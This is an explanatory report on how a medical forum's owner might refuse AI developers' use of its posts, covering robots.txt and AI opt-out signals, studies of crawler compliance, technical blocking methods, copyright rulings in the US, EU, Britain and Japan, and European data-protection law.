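The US government had done little to punish distillation by late 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October it had put no company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over the practice. That month Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on a bill that would have federal officials write guidance on preventing such attacks. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation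 in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and the government to impose sanctions.

Technical defences have pushed distillers towards other sources. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that developers may be able to stop direct collection but would find it much harder to stop distillers from buying other customers' conversations with a model. A developer has no more control over those copies than the forum has over an old crawl. According to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, many Chinese developers have turned to Google's models since Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences.

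## Can the owner refuse by telling or blocking crawlers?

An AI developer can suspend the accounts of suspected distillers, but anybody can read the health forum without an account. The forum can, however, leave instructions for crawlers. Website owners have done this since 1994 with robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a site. An owner who wants to keep OpenAI's training crawler away from everything except a page about the forum would write:

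```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /about/
```

The first line names the crawler. The second disallows the whole site, because every path begins with a slash, and the third makes an exception. An asterisk in place of "GPTBot" would apply the rules to every crawler that the file doesn't name elsewhere. An owner can therefore lift a ban by accident. If the forum bans all crawlers with an asterisk and then adds a rule to keep GPTBot out of one private folder, GPTBot follows only its own rule and may collect everything else.

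A robots.txt file covers which pages a crawler may fetch, not what anyone may do with them afterwards. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) describes a video in which Google explains the standard this way. A forum therefore can't use an ordinary rule to let Common Crawl archive a page while forbidding AI companies to train on the copy. The file also doesn't physically stop anyone from fetching pages. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the formal standard of 2022, under which the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

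AI companies partly make up for the missing distinction between uses by giving their crawlers separate names. Anthropic has ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for pages that a user asks for, and OpenAI also has three. Google offers Google-Extended, a name that no crawler uses. Owners can disallow it to tell Google not to train its Gemini models on pages that its ordinary crawler has collected, or look those pages up for answers in the Gemini app. This refusal does not cover the AI-written answers in Google Search, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Google-Extended*.

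The forum's owner has to know all these names. Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, lists more than 2,000 related to AI, according to Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*. A new crawler gets only the general rules until the owner hears about it. The post *aipref update*, about the work to replace this system, gives this weakness as a reason for letting owners state how others may use their content.

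### Newer ways to say no

Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, introduced one such statement, called Content Signals. The owner adds a line to robots.txt with "yes" or "no" for search, for input to AI answers and for training, leaving out any use they have no preference about. A forum that welcomes search engines would include "search=yes". Cloudflare's proposal went to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, in October 2025 as a draft due to expire the following April (IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025)). Mehri and colleagues found a Content Signals line on only 26 of 569 startup websites in October 2026.

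An IETF working group on AI preferences has spent nearly two years on a shared vocabulary and a way to attach it to web pages. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group has mostly agreed on what "training" and "search" mean but still disagrees about uses such as looking up a page to answer a question. An earlier draft by Keller and Thomson defined training as applying machine learning to data "to produce or improve a model". Fine-tuning improves an existing model, so this definition seems to include it.

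On 30 October 2026, Anthropic's Kevin Kelley proposed in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* that an owner could write "__usage_ai-training" in robots.txt where a crawler's name would normally go. The lines below it would then apply to training by every participating company. This needs no new syntax, so software that already reads robots.txt can handle it. Rules addressed to all crawlers with an asterisk do not count as a match. According to Sasson (2026) in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, a site with no rules under the new name has stated no training preference, even if it bans every crawler.

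Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI back the proposal, although it has no formal standing at the IETF. Anthropic has begun to support it, OpenAI promises to do so in the coming months and Google in 2027, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. Meta has made no commitment. The companies interpret the signal slightly differently. At Google, it will also stop Gemini from looking up the site's pages for its answers (Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). In its own robots.txt, Google has used the opt-out to keep 41 AI crawlers off Google Maps, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot but not Google-Extended (Rijo (2026), in *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt*).

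Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents publishers, told reporters that the signal was "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying text from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. This matters more to the forum than the wording of the standard, because much of the web already reaches training data this way, and a refusal that binds only the company's own crawler doesn't prevent it. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, objects that the draft treats silence as permission.

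Other formats would let owners set terms instead of simply refusing. Creative Commons, the organisation behind widely used copyright licences, has drafted signals that allow AI use on conditions such as giving credit or releasing the resulting model openly (*Preference Signals for AI Data Use*). *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a file through which a site could ask for consent and payment. All of them depend on the party collecting the text to cooperate, except where the law makes a refusal binding.

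### How many sites refuse

News publishers reacted fastest after OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) used Internet Archive copies to track changes in thousands of news sites' crawler rules. The share of reputable sites that banned at least one AI crawler rose from 23% to 50% in the four months after September 2023, and then more slowly.

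| Source | Sites and date | Share that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Reputable news sites, May 2025 | 60% ban at least one AI crawler |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Misinformation sites, May 2025 | 9% ban at least one AI crawler |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | The million most visited sites, August and September 2025 | 10.6% ban GPTBot (25.2% of the top thousand) |
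| Mehri and colleagues | 569 startup sites, 7 October 2026 | 3.2% ban at least one training crawler |

More recently, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November 2026 and could read the robots.txt of 6,368. Of these, 16.8% banned GPTBot, 17.8% banned Common Crawl's crawler and 6.7% banned OpenAI's search crawler. AnswerIndex first reported 25.2% for GPTBot because it had counted a site's refusal to serve the file as a ban, although the standard lets crawlers treat such a site as having no restrictions. The studies sampled very different sites, so their figures can't be combined into one trend. Only the news figures follow the same group over time.

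Many owners also state their refusal where a crawler can't read it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an audit of C4, an older corpus of web text, in which robots.txt restricted about 5% of the content but terms of service restricted 45%. The forum's owner may have prohibited AI training in its terms years ago and still have a robots.txt that allows all crawlers.

Some publishers now ban every crawler except those they list, so they don't have to track new names. Dow Jones did this in May 2026 for the *Wall Street Journal* and its other consumer news sites. The *Journal* exempts more than 60 bots, including three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the newspaper's parent company. Deck reports that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers ban all bots by default.

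### Do crawlers obey?

The best controlled evidence comes from *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), in which Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University changed one busy site's robots.txt file every two weeks. They started with almost no restrictions, then asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, then confined most to one section, and finally banned most from every page. Eight bots, mostly search crawlers such as Googlebot, were exempt from the last two versions.

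During the full ban, a crawler was still allowed to fetch robots.txt, so Kim and colleagues measured compliance as the share of a crawler's requests that went to that file. A crawler that read the file and left would score 100%. Weighted by the number of requests, average compliance was 62% for the delay, 31% for the single section and 26% for the full ban. The figure for the delay overstates how much crawlers obeyed the rule, since many of them already waited that long before it existed.

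| Crawler | Operator and main use | Promised to obey in 2025? | Compliance with the full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training | Yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training | Yes | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, users' requests | Yes | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple, AI search | Yes | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, AI search | No | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance, training | No | 3% |
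| Python-requests | Anyone, general scraping | Unknown | 1% |

The main training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out when robots.txt barred them, but GPTBot's compliance was lower, at 31%, when the file confined it to one section. Applebot may have scored low because the file did not name it, so it could have followed the open rules for Googlebot instead. Kim and colleagues did not establish the cause. In an earlier test that they summarise, six of seven AI crawlers obeyed, as their operators had promised, while Bytespider disobeyed and its operator had made no such promise.

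The last row of the table matters more to the forum than the averages over "bots". Python-requests is a free tool that any programmer can use to download pages, and a small company that wants 10,000 medical exchanges would more likely write a short script with it than run a named crawler. A script can also identify itself as Googlebot or an ordinary browser. Kim and colleagues found signs of impersonation for 18 well-known bots. About 58% of the visits they recorded came from visitors that matched no known bot, a group that includes people and any scrapers posing as people.

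Crawlers can be slow to detect a new rule. In the full-ban test, 15 of the 47 bots never fetched robots.txt while the ban was in force, and fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week.

The large AI companies' crawlers can read robots.txt often even if it accounts for a small share of their requests. ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI visits to publishers, counted about a billion requests from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI over 30 days in autumn 2026, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million fetches. Abu-Fadel notes that ScalePost tracked more than 50 publisher properties, so the crawlers fetched the file up to 1,000 times a day per property on average, and once a day would be enough to keep up with changes. The figure doesn't show whether the crawlers then obeyed the file.

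ChatGPT-User obeyed the ban in 2025, but OpenAI has since dropped its commitment to follow robots.txt when a user asks ChatGPT to open a page, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reports new data showing the program on sites that had disallowed it. OpenAI still tells owners that they can refuse training by disallowing GPTBot. Deck cites Cloudflare's finding that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to get around bans.

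### Blocking by force

An owner who doesn't want to rely on crawlers' good behaviour can have the server refuse requests. *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes a local news publisher in California that did this. The simplest method checks the name the visitor gives. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested thousands of news homepages under ClaudeBot's name, 24.8% of the reputable sites refused, although those sites had answered the same program under another name. A scraper can avoid this check by changing the name it gives.

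Better *bot detection* also looks at the network a request comes from and how the visitor behaves. Nearly all genuine GPTBot traffic in the Duke data came from Microsoft's network, so a "GPTBot" from elsewhere is probably fake. This kind of detection stops many more bots. People Inc., a large magazine publisher, went from blocking 2,000 different bots to more than 30,000 when it began refusing them by default in early 2026. But the owner usually has to pay for the service, and some real readers will be locked out or have to prove they are human. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use for this, annoy readers, and AI now solves many of them easily. Detection doesn't affect copies held by crawlers the site admits, such as an archive's.

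A *rate limit* caps how many pages one visitor can load in a given time. It protects a server from overload and barely affects readers, but it does little to stop someone who wants a small archive. At one page every 30 seconds, a single scraper would need about three and a half days to download the forum's 10,000 exchanges. With 100 internet addresses, it would need 50 minutes. A model owner who takes the pages from an old Common Crawl release avoids the limit entirely.

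A *proof-of-work page* makes the visitor's computer solve a small calculation before it shows the text. If each page took two seconds, a crawler would need 63 years of computing on one processor core to collect a billion pages, but under six hours to collect the forum's archive. Proof of work can therefore discourage bulk collection for pretraining, but it barely slows down somebody collecting for fine-tuning. Readers also wait a little longer for each page, and people with old phones wait longest. If one scraper publishes the text it collected, as the ChatDoctor researchers did with their medical conversations, others can use it without doing the calculations.

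With a *login wall*, the forum would show its answers only to registered members. This keeps out ordinary crawlers and lets the owner see which account downloaded 10,000 pages in a night. In October 2026, Reddit announced a shift to a logged-in experience, according to a TechCrunch headline listed in *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* (Owen, 2026). For the health forum, a wall would nearly defeat the purpose of publishing the answers, because patients would need an account and could no longer find the answers through a search engine. Members could still copy answers to other sites, and pages crawled before the wall went up would stay in circulation.

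Under *pay-per-crawl*, a site charges automated visitors for a page instead of refusing them. Human readers are unaffected if the site can tell them from scrapers, but this is hard, and a scraper that passes for a human pays nothing. A model owner can also avoid the charge by buying the text from someone who scraped it earlier. Big publishers have more bargaining power than the forum does. News Corp's deal with OpenAI, for example, is reportedly worth more than $250 million.

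OpenAI conceded in a 2024 position paper that robots.txt is an incomplete solution, because people quote and repost text on sites its creators don't control. Every barrier on the forum's own server has the same limitation. Together, these barriers can reduce how much new text strangers collect and make it harder to collect, especially for companies that want the whole web. They help least against a determined model owner who wants one small archive.

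### The case against blocking broadly

The first drawback of refusing is that the owner's forum may become harder to find. Patients find it through search engines, and some crawlers collect pages for both search and AI. *terms.txt* cites Cloudflare's description of small sites having to choose between allowing AI training and losing discoverability. Microsoft warns that sites may become less visible in its AI products if they refuse to have their pages looked up for AI answers.

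The loss is smaller than it used to be, though, because search sends fewer readers when an AI summary answers the question first. The Pew Research Center followed 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of Google visits with an AI summary and 15% of those without one, although Pew doesn't claim that the summary caused the difference. An owner can also avoid much of the loss by blocking training crawlers but allowing search crawlers. Only 15 of the 569 startups in Mehri and colleagues' sample did so.

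Blocking crawlers hurts researchers and archives more than large AI companies. OpenAI and Google can run their own crawlers or sign licences, while a university group usually can't. Among the crawlers AnswerIndex reported on, Common Crawl's was banned most often, yet open projects such as Olmo 3 depend on its archive. Deck links to a report that more than 340 local news outlets limit the Internet Archive's access to their journalism. Research on the spread of blocking also depends on such archives. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used the Internet Archive to track blocking by news sites, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used Common Crawl to track it across the most visited sites of all kinds.

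Broad blocking could also make models worse by removing more careful sources from their training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting banned GPTBot, against 4% of those rated low. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's tokens from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that the bans caused this rise, and other changes in the web or in Common Crawl could explain a shift of three points.

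Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also found that misinformation sites rarely ban crawlers in robots.txt, but 25.6% of them refused requests under ClaudeBot's name, a slightly higher share than among reputable sites. A developer who reads only robots.txt would therefore overestimate how open misinformation sites are. The effect of opt-outs on finished models seems to depend on the subject. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on web text with and without the sites that had opted out. Leaving those sites out made almost no difference to general knowledge, but the models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

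One forum's refusal would not noticeably change any large model. But if most good medical sites refused, patients who ask a chatbot about ibuprofen might get answers based on worse sources, even if they have never heard of the forum. That is a reason for the forum to consider licensing its archive to developers on conditions, or giving it to researchers, while refusing everyone else.

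## What does copyright law let the owner refuse?

A licence with conditions is useful only if the forum could also refuse permission, and copyright is the main law that might let it. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts or ideas. If a doctor on the forum writes four sentences about why ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, other people may not copy those sentences without permission or a legal exception, but anyone may repeat the fact. Training is hard to classify because a model owner mostly wants the medical facts, which nobody owns, but has to copy the doctors' wording to get them.

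Lawyers look at three acts separately. A crawler copies a doctor's online exchange about ibuprofen when it downloads and stores the page. Training produces more copies as programs clean the text and load it, and courts disagree about whether the finished weights also contain one. Later, the model may reproduce the doctor's answer almost word for word when a user asks about ibuprofen. A court can find one of these acts lawful and another unlawful in the same case.

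The forum also has to own the rights it wants to enforce. Patients normally own the copyright in their questions, and doctors or their employers own it in the answers, unless they have signed it away. Many sites get only a non-exclusive licence from the people who post. That licence lets the site publish the posts, but in the United States it doesn't entitle the site to sue others for copying them.

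### Fair use in three American cases

American copyright law has no rule written for AI training, so courts apply *fair use*, a general exception. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the work's market. Copying for a new purpose, which judges call transformative use, is more likely to qualify.

| Case | What the company copied | Where the copies came from | Was the training fair use? |
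|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic, June 2025 | Millions of books, for Claude | Pirate websites, and printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned | Yes, but building a library of pirated copies was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta, June 2025 | Books by 13 authors, for Llama | Pirate websites | Yes, on the evidence these authors offered |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, September 2026 | 2,243 editorial summaries, for a legal search engine | A contractor that used Thomson Reuters' database | No |

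In the first case, Judge William Alsup looked at how Anthropic had obtained each set of copies and what it did with them. He held that training Claude on books was fair because the model learned from them to write something different. Scanning printed books the company had bought was also fair, but downloading millions of pirated books for a permanent library was not. The authors had not claimed that Claude repeated their books to users, so Alsup didn't have to rule on output.

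Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Martínez-Olguín rejected objections that the payout was too small (TechSpot, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, 2026) and set aside roughly $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers (Law360, *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files.

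The forum could not have shared in this settlement, which covered only books whose owners had registered them in time with the US Copyright Office. In any US lawsuit, the owner of an American work must register it before suing. The owner can usually claim statutory damages, which are $750 or more per work and don't require proof of a loss, only if the registration came before the copying or within three months of publication. Few forums register their posts, so most would have to prove how much money they lost because of one model's training. A scraper also doesn't need a pirate site to get the forum's text, because it can download the text from the forum itself.

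Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court also ruled for the model owner, but he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He was worried about market dilution, in which a model turns out huge numbers of competing works and people may buy fewer of the originals, even if no output copies any of them. The 13 authors suing Meta had barely raised this point and had no useful evidence for it. They argued instead that Llama could repeat their text, although nobody had got it to produce more than 50 words from any of their books. They also claimed the licence fees that Meta hadn't paid them. Chhabria called this circular, since anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee for that copying.

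The forum's fear that patients will ask a chatbot instead of visiting is close to market dilution. But the forum would need records showing that visitors had left, and evidence that they left because of this chatbot rather than Google's summaries or a rival's product.

The third case comes closest to fine-tuning. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how Ross trained it in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database.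 Each memo was a labelled example, much like the forum's exchanges. The court found that Ross had copied the wording of the questions. The passages came from court opinions, which nobody owns.

The appeals court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, because the editors had to choose which point to cover and how to word it. It also held that Ross's use of them was not fair use. Ross had advertised itself as a rival to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only for training and never republished them. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court treated training as an intermediate step towards a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best".

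The court also disagreed with Chhabria about lost licence fees. Ross had argued that no market existed for headnotes as training data. According to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), the judges found that one was developing rapidly and noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI products on its headnotes. They upheld the ruling of Judge Stephanos Bibas, who had called the market for data to train legal AI "obvious" (quoted in Barry Sookman, *ai training copyright infringement and fair use thomson reuters v ross*, 2025).

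Mills's headline overstates the ruling. The developing market was one consideration among several, and Montgomery-Reeves stressed that Ross's system only retrieved existing passages and was not generative AI. Thomson Reuters had itself told the court that its dispute differed from others about AI training (Hughes, 2025, *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*). The ruling binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in New York and California, where the largest suits over chatbots are. Even so, copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in those suits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

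The three rulings don't settle whether the forum would win against a start-up that fine-tuned a model on its 10,000 exchanges and offered patients a medical chatbot. Like Ross, the start-up would have taken a rival's editorial work to build a substitute for the rival's service. But its chatbot would write new sentences, which Ross's engine did not, and that feature persuaded Alsup. The forum would also find it harder than Thomson Reuters did to show a market for its archive as training data, because it has never sold its text or trained a model on it. Licensing the archive to even one developer would help.

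The suits against OpenAI may bring an answer on generative models. Judge Sidney Stein in New York has handled them together since April 2025, including the 2023 suits by the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*. In October 2025, he let authors pursue a claim about ChatGPT's output because a jury could find its detailed summaries of their novels too similar to the books. According to Mills, the cases that will test generative AI directly were still under way in late October 2026.

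### Getting around a block

A separate American law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The owner has to show only that somebody circumvented the measure, not that the later use was unfair. Statutory damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act. If a court counted each page of the forum's archive as a separate act, a scraper who bypassed a login wall to download 10,000 pages would owe at least $2 million, although a court might well count the whole download as one act.

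It is hard to decide what counts as a lock. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt file. Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to the lawn. A password comes much closer to the statute's wording. CAPTCHAs, rate limits and bot detection lie somewhere in between, and owners are now suing over them. In October 2025, Reddit accused Perplexity and three scraping companies of getting around Google's defences to collect Reddit posts from search results. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on 19 October 2026. Mills reports that they accuse it of scraping in breach of their terms of service and of circumventing technical protection.

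If such claims succeed, it would be unlawful to bypass even a barrier that a determined scraper can defeat in an afternoon. The forum would then have a reason to block known scrapers, even if some of them get through.

Terms of service offer less protection than their wording suggests. A visitor who never agreed to them may not be bound. American courts have also refused to let sites use contract law as a substitute for a copyright they don't own. In 2024, Judge William Alsup dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against the scraping company Bright Data, partly because X held only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts and was trying to control copying that copyright law leaves to those users. A forum with the same kind of licence would probably face the same objection.

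### The European opt-out

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive, which predates ChatGPT, has two exceptions for *text and data mining*, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 allows universities, other research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries to copy works they can lawfully access for scientific research. Owners can't opt out of this exception, so if an Italian university collects the forum's public pages for research, a refusal in robots.txt doesn't affect its right to do so.

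Article 4 covers everybody else, including companies that train commercial models. They may copy any work they can lawfully access unless the owner has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online. So developers may copy the forum's posts if it says nothing, but unlicensed copying for mining is infringement once it has validly refused. The article doesn't settle what happens to copies a developer lawfully made before the refusal.

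Whether an owner's refusal counts then depends on whether it is machine-readable. The directive's preamble mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions, which are normally in prose. In the leading German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded his photo in 2021 to check it against its caption for a dataset used to train image generators. The stock agency that displayed the photo had banned automated downloading in its terms. In September 2024, a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research exception, but suggested that prose might be machine-readable now that AI can understand it. In December 2025, the higher court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION, and held that the agency's prose was not machine-readable with the technology available in 2021.

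That reasoning leaves room for a different result about copying done today, now that chatbots can interpret terms of service. But refusing only in prose terms, as many sites still do, is risky. Naming individual crawlers is also risky. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court found that Dutch news publishers had not validly reserved their rights against a news-monitoring company, because their robots.txt files disallowed only certain AI bots. The forum would do better to put a general refusal of training in both robots.txt and its terms.

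The AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting Article 4 refusals. The Act's preamble extends this to models trained outside Europe, so that developers can't gain an advantage by training under more lenient laws. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Companies that sign it promise to follow robots.txt, not to bypass technical barriers, and to give owners a contact for complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta refused.

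This duty barely applies to the model owner the forum has most reason to fear. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. ChatDoctor's few hours of training used far less than a third of the computing power used to train LLaMA. A start-up that did the same with the forum's archive would still have to respect an Article 4 refusal, but the AI Act would not require it to have a copyright policy or publish a summary of its training data.

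A German court has been stricter about text that a model can repeat. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. In November 2025, a Munich court held that the models' weights contained the lyrics and that this was itself a copy. In the court's view, Article 4 covers the copies that a developer needs for analysis but not works that remain fixed in the finished model. It also held that OpenAI, not the users who typed the requests, was responsible for the output. This was a first-instance ruling, so a higher court could overturn it. If it stands, an owner could sue over memorised text without having opted out. The ruling would not cover a model that learned how doctors answer patients but can't recite any of the answers.

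In 2025 a Hungarian court put the wider questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answers bind courts in every member state. Like Company, a news publisher, had sued Google after Google's chatbot summarised one of the publisher's articles. The Hungarian court asked whether training a chatbot involves copying works, whether Article 4 permits it, and whether the company running the chatbot is responsible when a user's request leads the chatbot to display a publisher's text.

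### Britain and Japan

British law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company that trained a commercial model on the forum's text in Britain would probably need a licence, but it could train abroad instead. Getty Images, the photo agency, dropped its claim over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court in London also held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy because they don't store the pictures. A week later, the Munich court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about song lyrics. Japan is far more permissive. Since 2019, its copyright act has allowed companies to copy works for data analysis, including commercial training, and it has no general opt-out. The exception doesn't apply if the copying would unreasonably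 harm the owner. Government guidance from 2024 suggests that this could include bypassing robots.txt or a password to collect material that its owner sells, or plans to sell, as a dataset. Under the same guidance, the exception doesn't cover fine-tuning that aims to make a model reproduce the creative expression in its training material.

### Who should have to ask?

Developers argue that copyright never protected what a model takes from a text. Someone who reads a thousand medical answers and then gives advice owes the doctors nothing, and on this view a program that learns the same general patterns shouldn't owe them anything either. Developers also argue that a pretraining corpus contains billions of pages, with too many owners for anyone to find, let alone pay. Requiring permission, they say, would leave training to the few companies rich enough to buy large archives.

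Some groups that speak for authors share part of this worry. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the ruling damages fair use and misapplies merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. For example, there are only a few ways for a doctor to warn against exceeding a certain daily dose. If courts protected such sentences, people would find it harder to pass on the fact.

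Rights holders answer that a model, unlike a human reader, can serve millions of people at once, often in competition with the people whose work made it useful. They see licences between publishers and AI companies as proof that payment is practical, and they object to opt-outs because these burden every small owner instead of the company that wants the text. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) thinks the appeals court's reasoning will also apply to chatbots.

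The developers' argument that there are too many rights holders to ask is strong for pretraining but much weaker for fine-tuning. A start-up that wants the forum's archive can ask the forum for permission. The forum may first have to clear the rights with its doctors and patients, but it is a single organisation with a list of its members. The analogy with a human reader is also less convincing here, because the start-up chose these 10,000 exchanges to imitate the service that produced them.

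Going to court is expensive for both sides. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and the case is still unfinished after Ross lost its appeal in 2026. Ross closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). A threat to sue may stop a small company even where the law is unclear, but a forum that had to sue might have to close too.

### Finding out that the text was used

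An owner can't enforce any of these rights without knowing that somebody used the text. The claimants who got furthest had unusually good evidence. In the Anthropic case, the books could be identified from the pirate libraries' catalogues. GEMA could show lyrics in the chatbot's output. In the Ross case, Bibas compared the headnotes with the questions in Ross's training memos and with the court opinions behind them. For 2,243 headnotes in a batch of 2,830, he found the question so close to the headnote, and so far from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

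The forum would have none of this at the start. American courts can order a company to hand over its training files, but only after the owner has filed a complaint with enough facts to make the copying plausible. In December 2025, French senators introduced a bill under which a court would presume that an AI company had used a work once the owner produced some indication that made this likely. The company would then have to prove otherwise. The forum would still need that first indication, and it might never find one if a start-up fine-tuned a model on the forum's archive in private.

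## What does data-protection law add when the text is about people?

Data-protection law applies to a text because it describes a person, regardless of who wrote it or owns the copyright. A patient described in a forum post may therefore have a claim against a model owner even if the forum has none. In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person.

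Suppose a woman posting on the forum as "anna_73" writes that her father, a retired baker in a small town she names, takes ramipril for his blood pressure, and asks whether he can also take ibuprofen. The post contains no full name, but his neighbours would recognise him. The post is still personal data even though anyone can read it, and a company needs a legal ground to copy it.

Under the GDPR, the rights belong to Anna and to her father, who may not know that the post exists. The doctor has rights too if the answer gives a name. The forum has none, because the GDPR protects people and not companies, though it is responsible for how it handles its patients' data. The forum can't object on the patients' behalf, but they can ask a non-profit organisation, such as the Vienna privacy group noyb, to complain for them.

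### The ground that developers rely on

Developers can't ask millions of strangers for consent, so most rely on *legitimate interest*, which allows a company to use personal data without consent if the use passes a three-step test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how the test applies to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

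The company must first state an interest that is lawful, precise and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives the example of developing a chatbot to assist users, so a start-up building a medical chatbot would probably pass this step.

Next, the company has to show that it needs the data and that no less intrusive method would work. A regulator could ask the start-up why it didn't remove names and places first, or use fewer exchanges.

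The last step is to weigh the company's interest against those of the people in the text, and much depends on what they could reasonably expect. The EDPB recommends that regulators consider whether the data was public, whether the person has any relationship with the company, what kind of site the data came from, and whether the person knows the data is online. Anna expected strangers to read her question about her father's illness, but she had no dealings with the start-up and no reason to expect a chatbot to be trained on what she wrote.

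A company that would fail the GDPR's legitimate-interests balancing test can add safeguards. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* lists examples from the EDPB, including replacing names with codes and offering an unconditional opt-out from the outset.

The EDPB went further in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted in July. According to Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* (2026), the guidelines cover fine-tuning as well as pretraining, and companies that buy a dataset as well as those that scrape. A start-up that used the HealthCareMagic conversations would therefore have to justify its own use, even though other people collected them.

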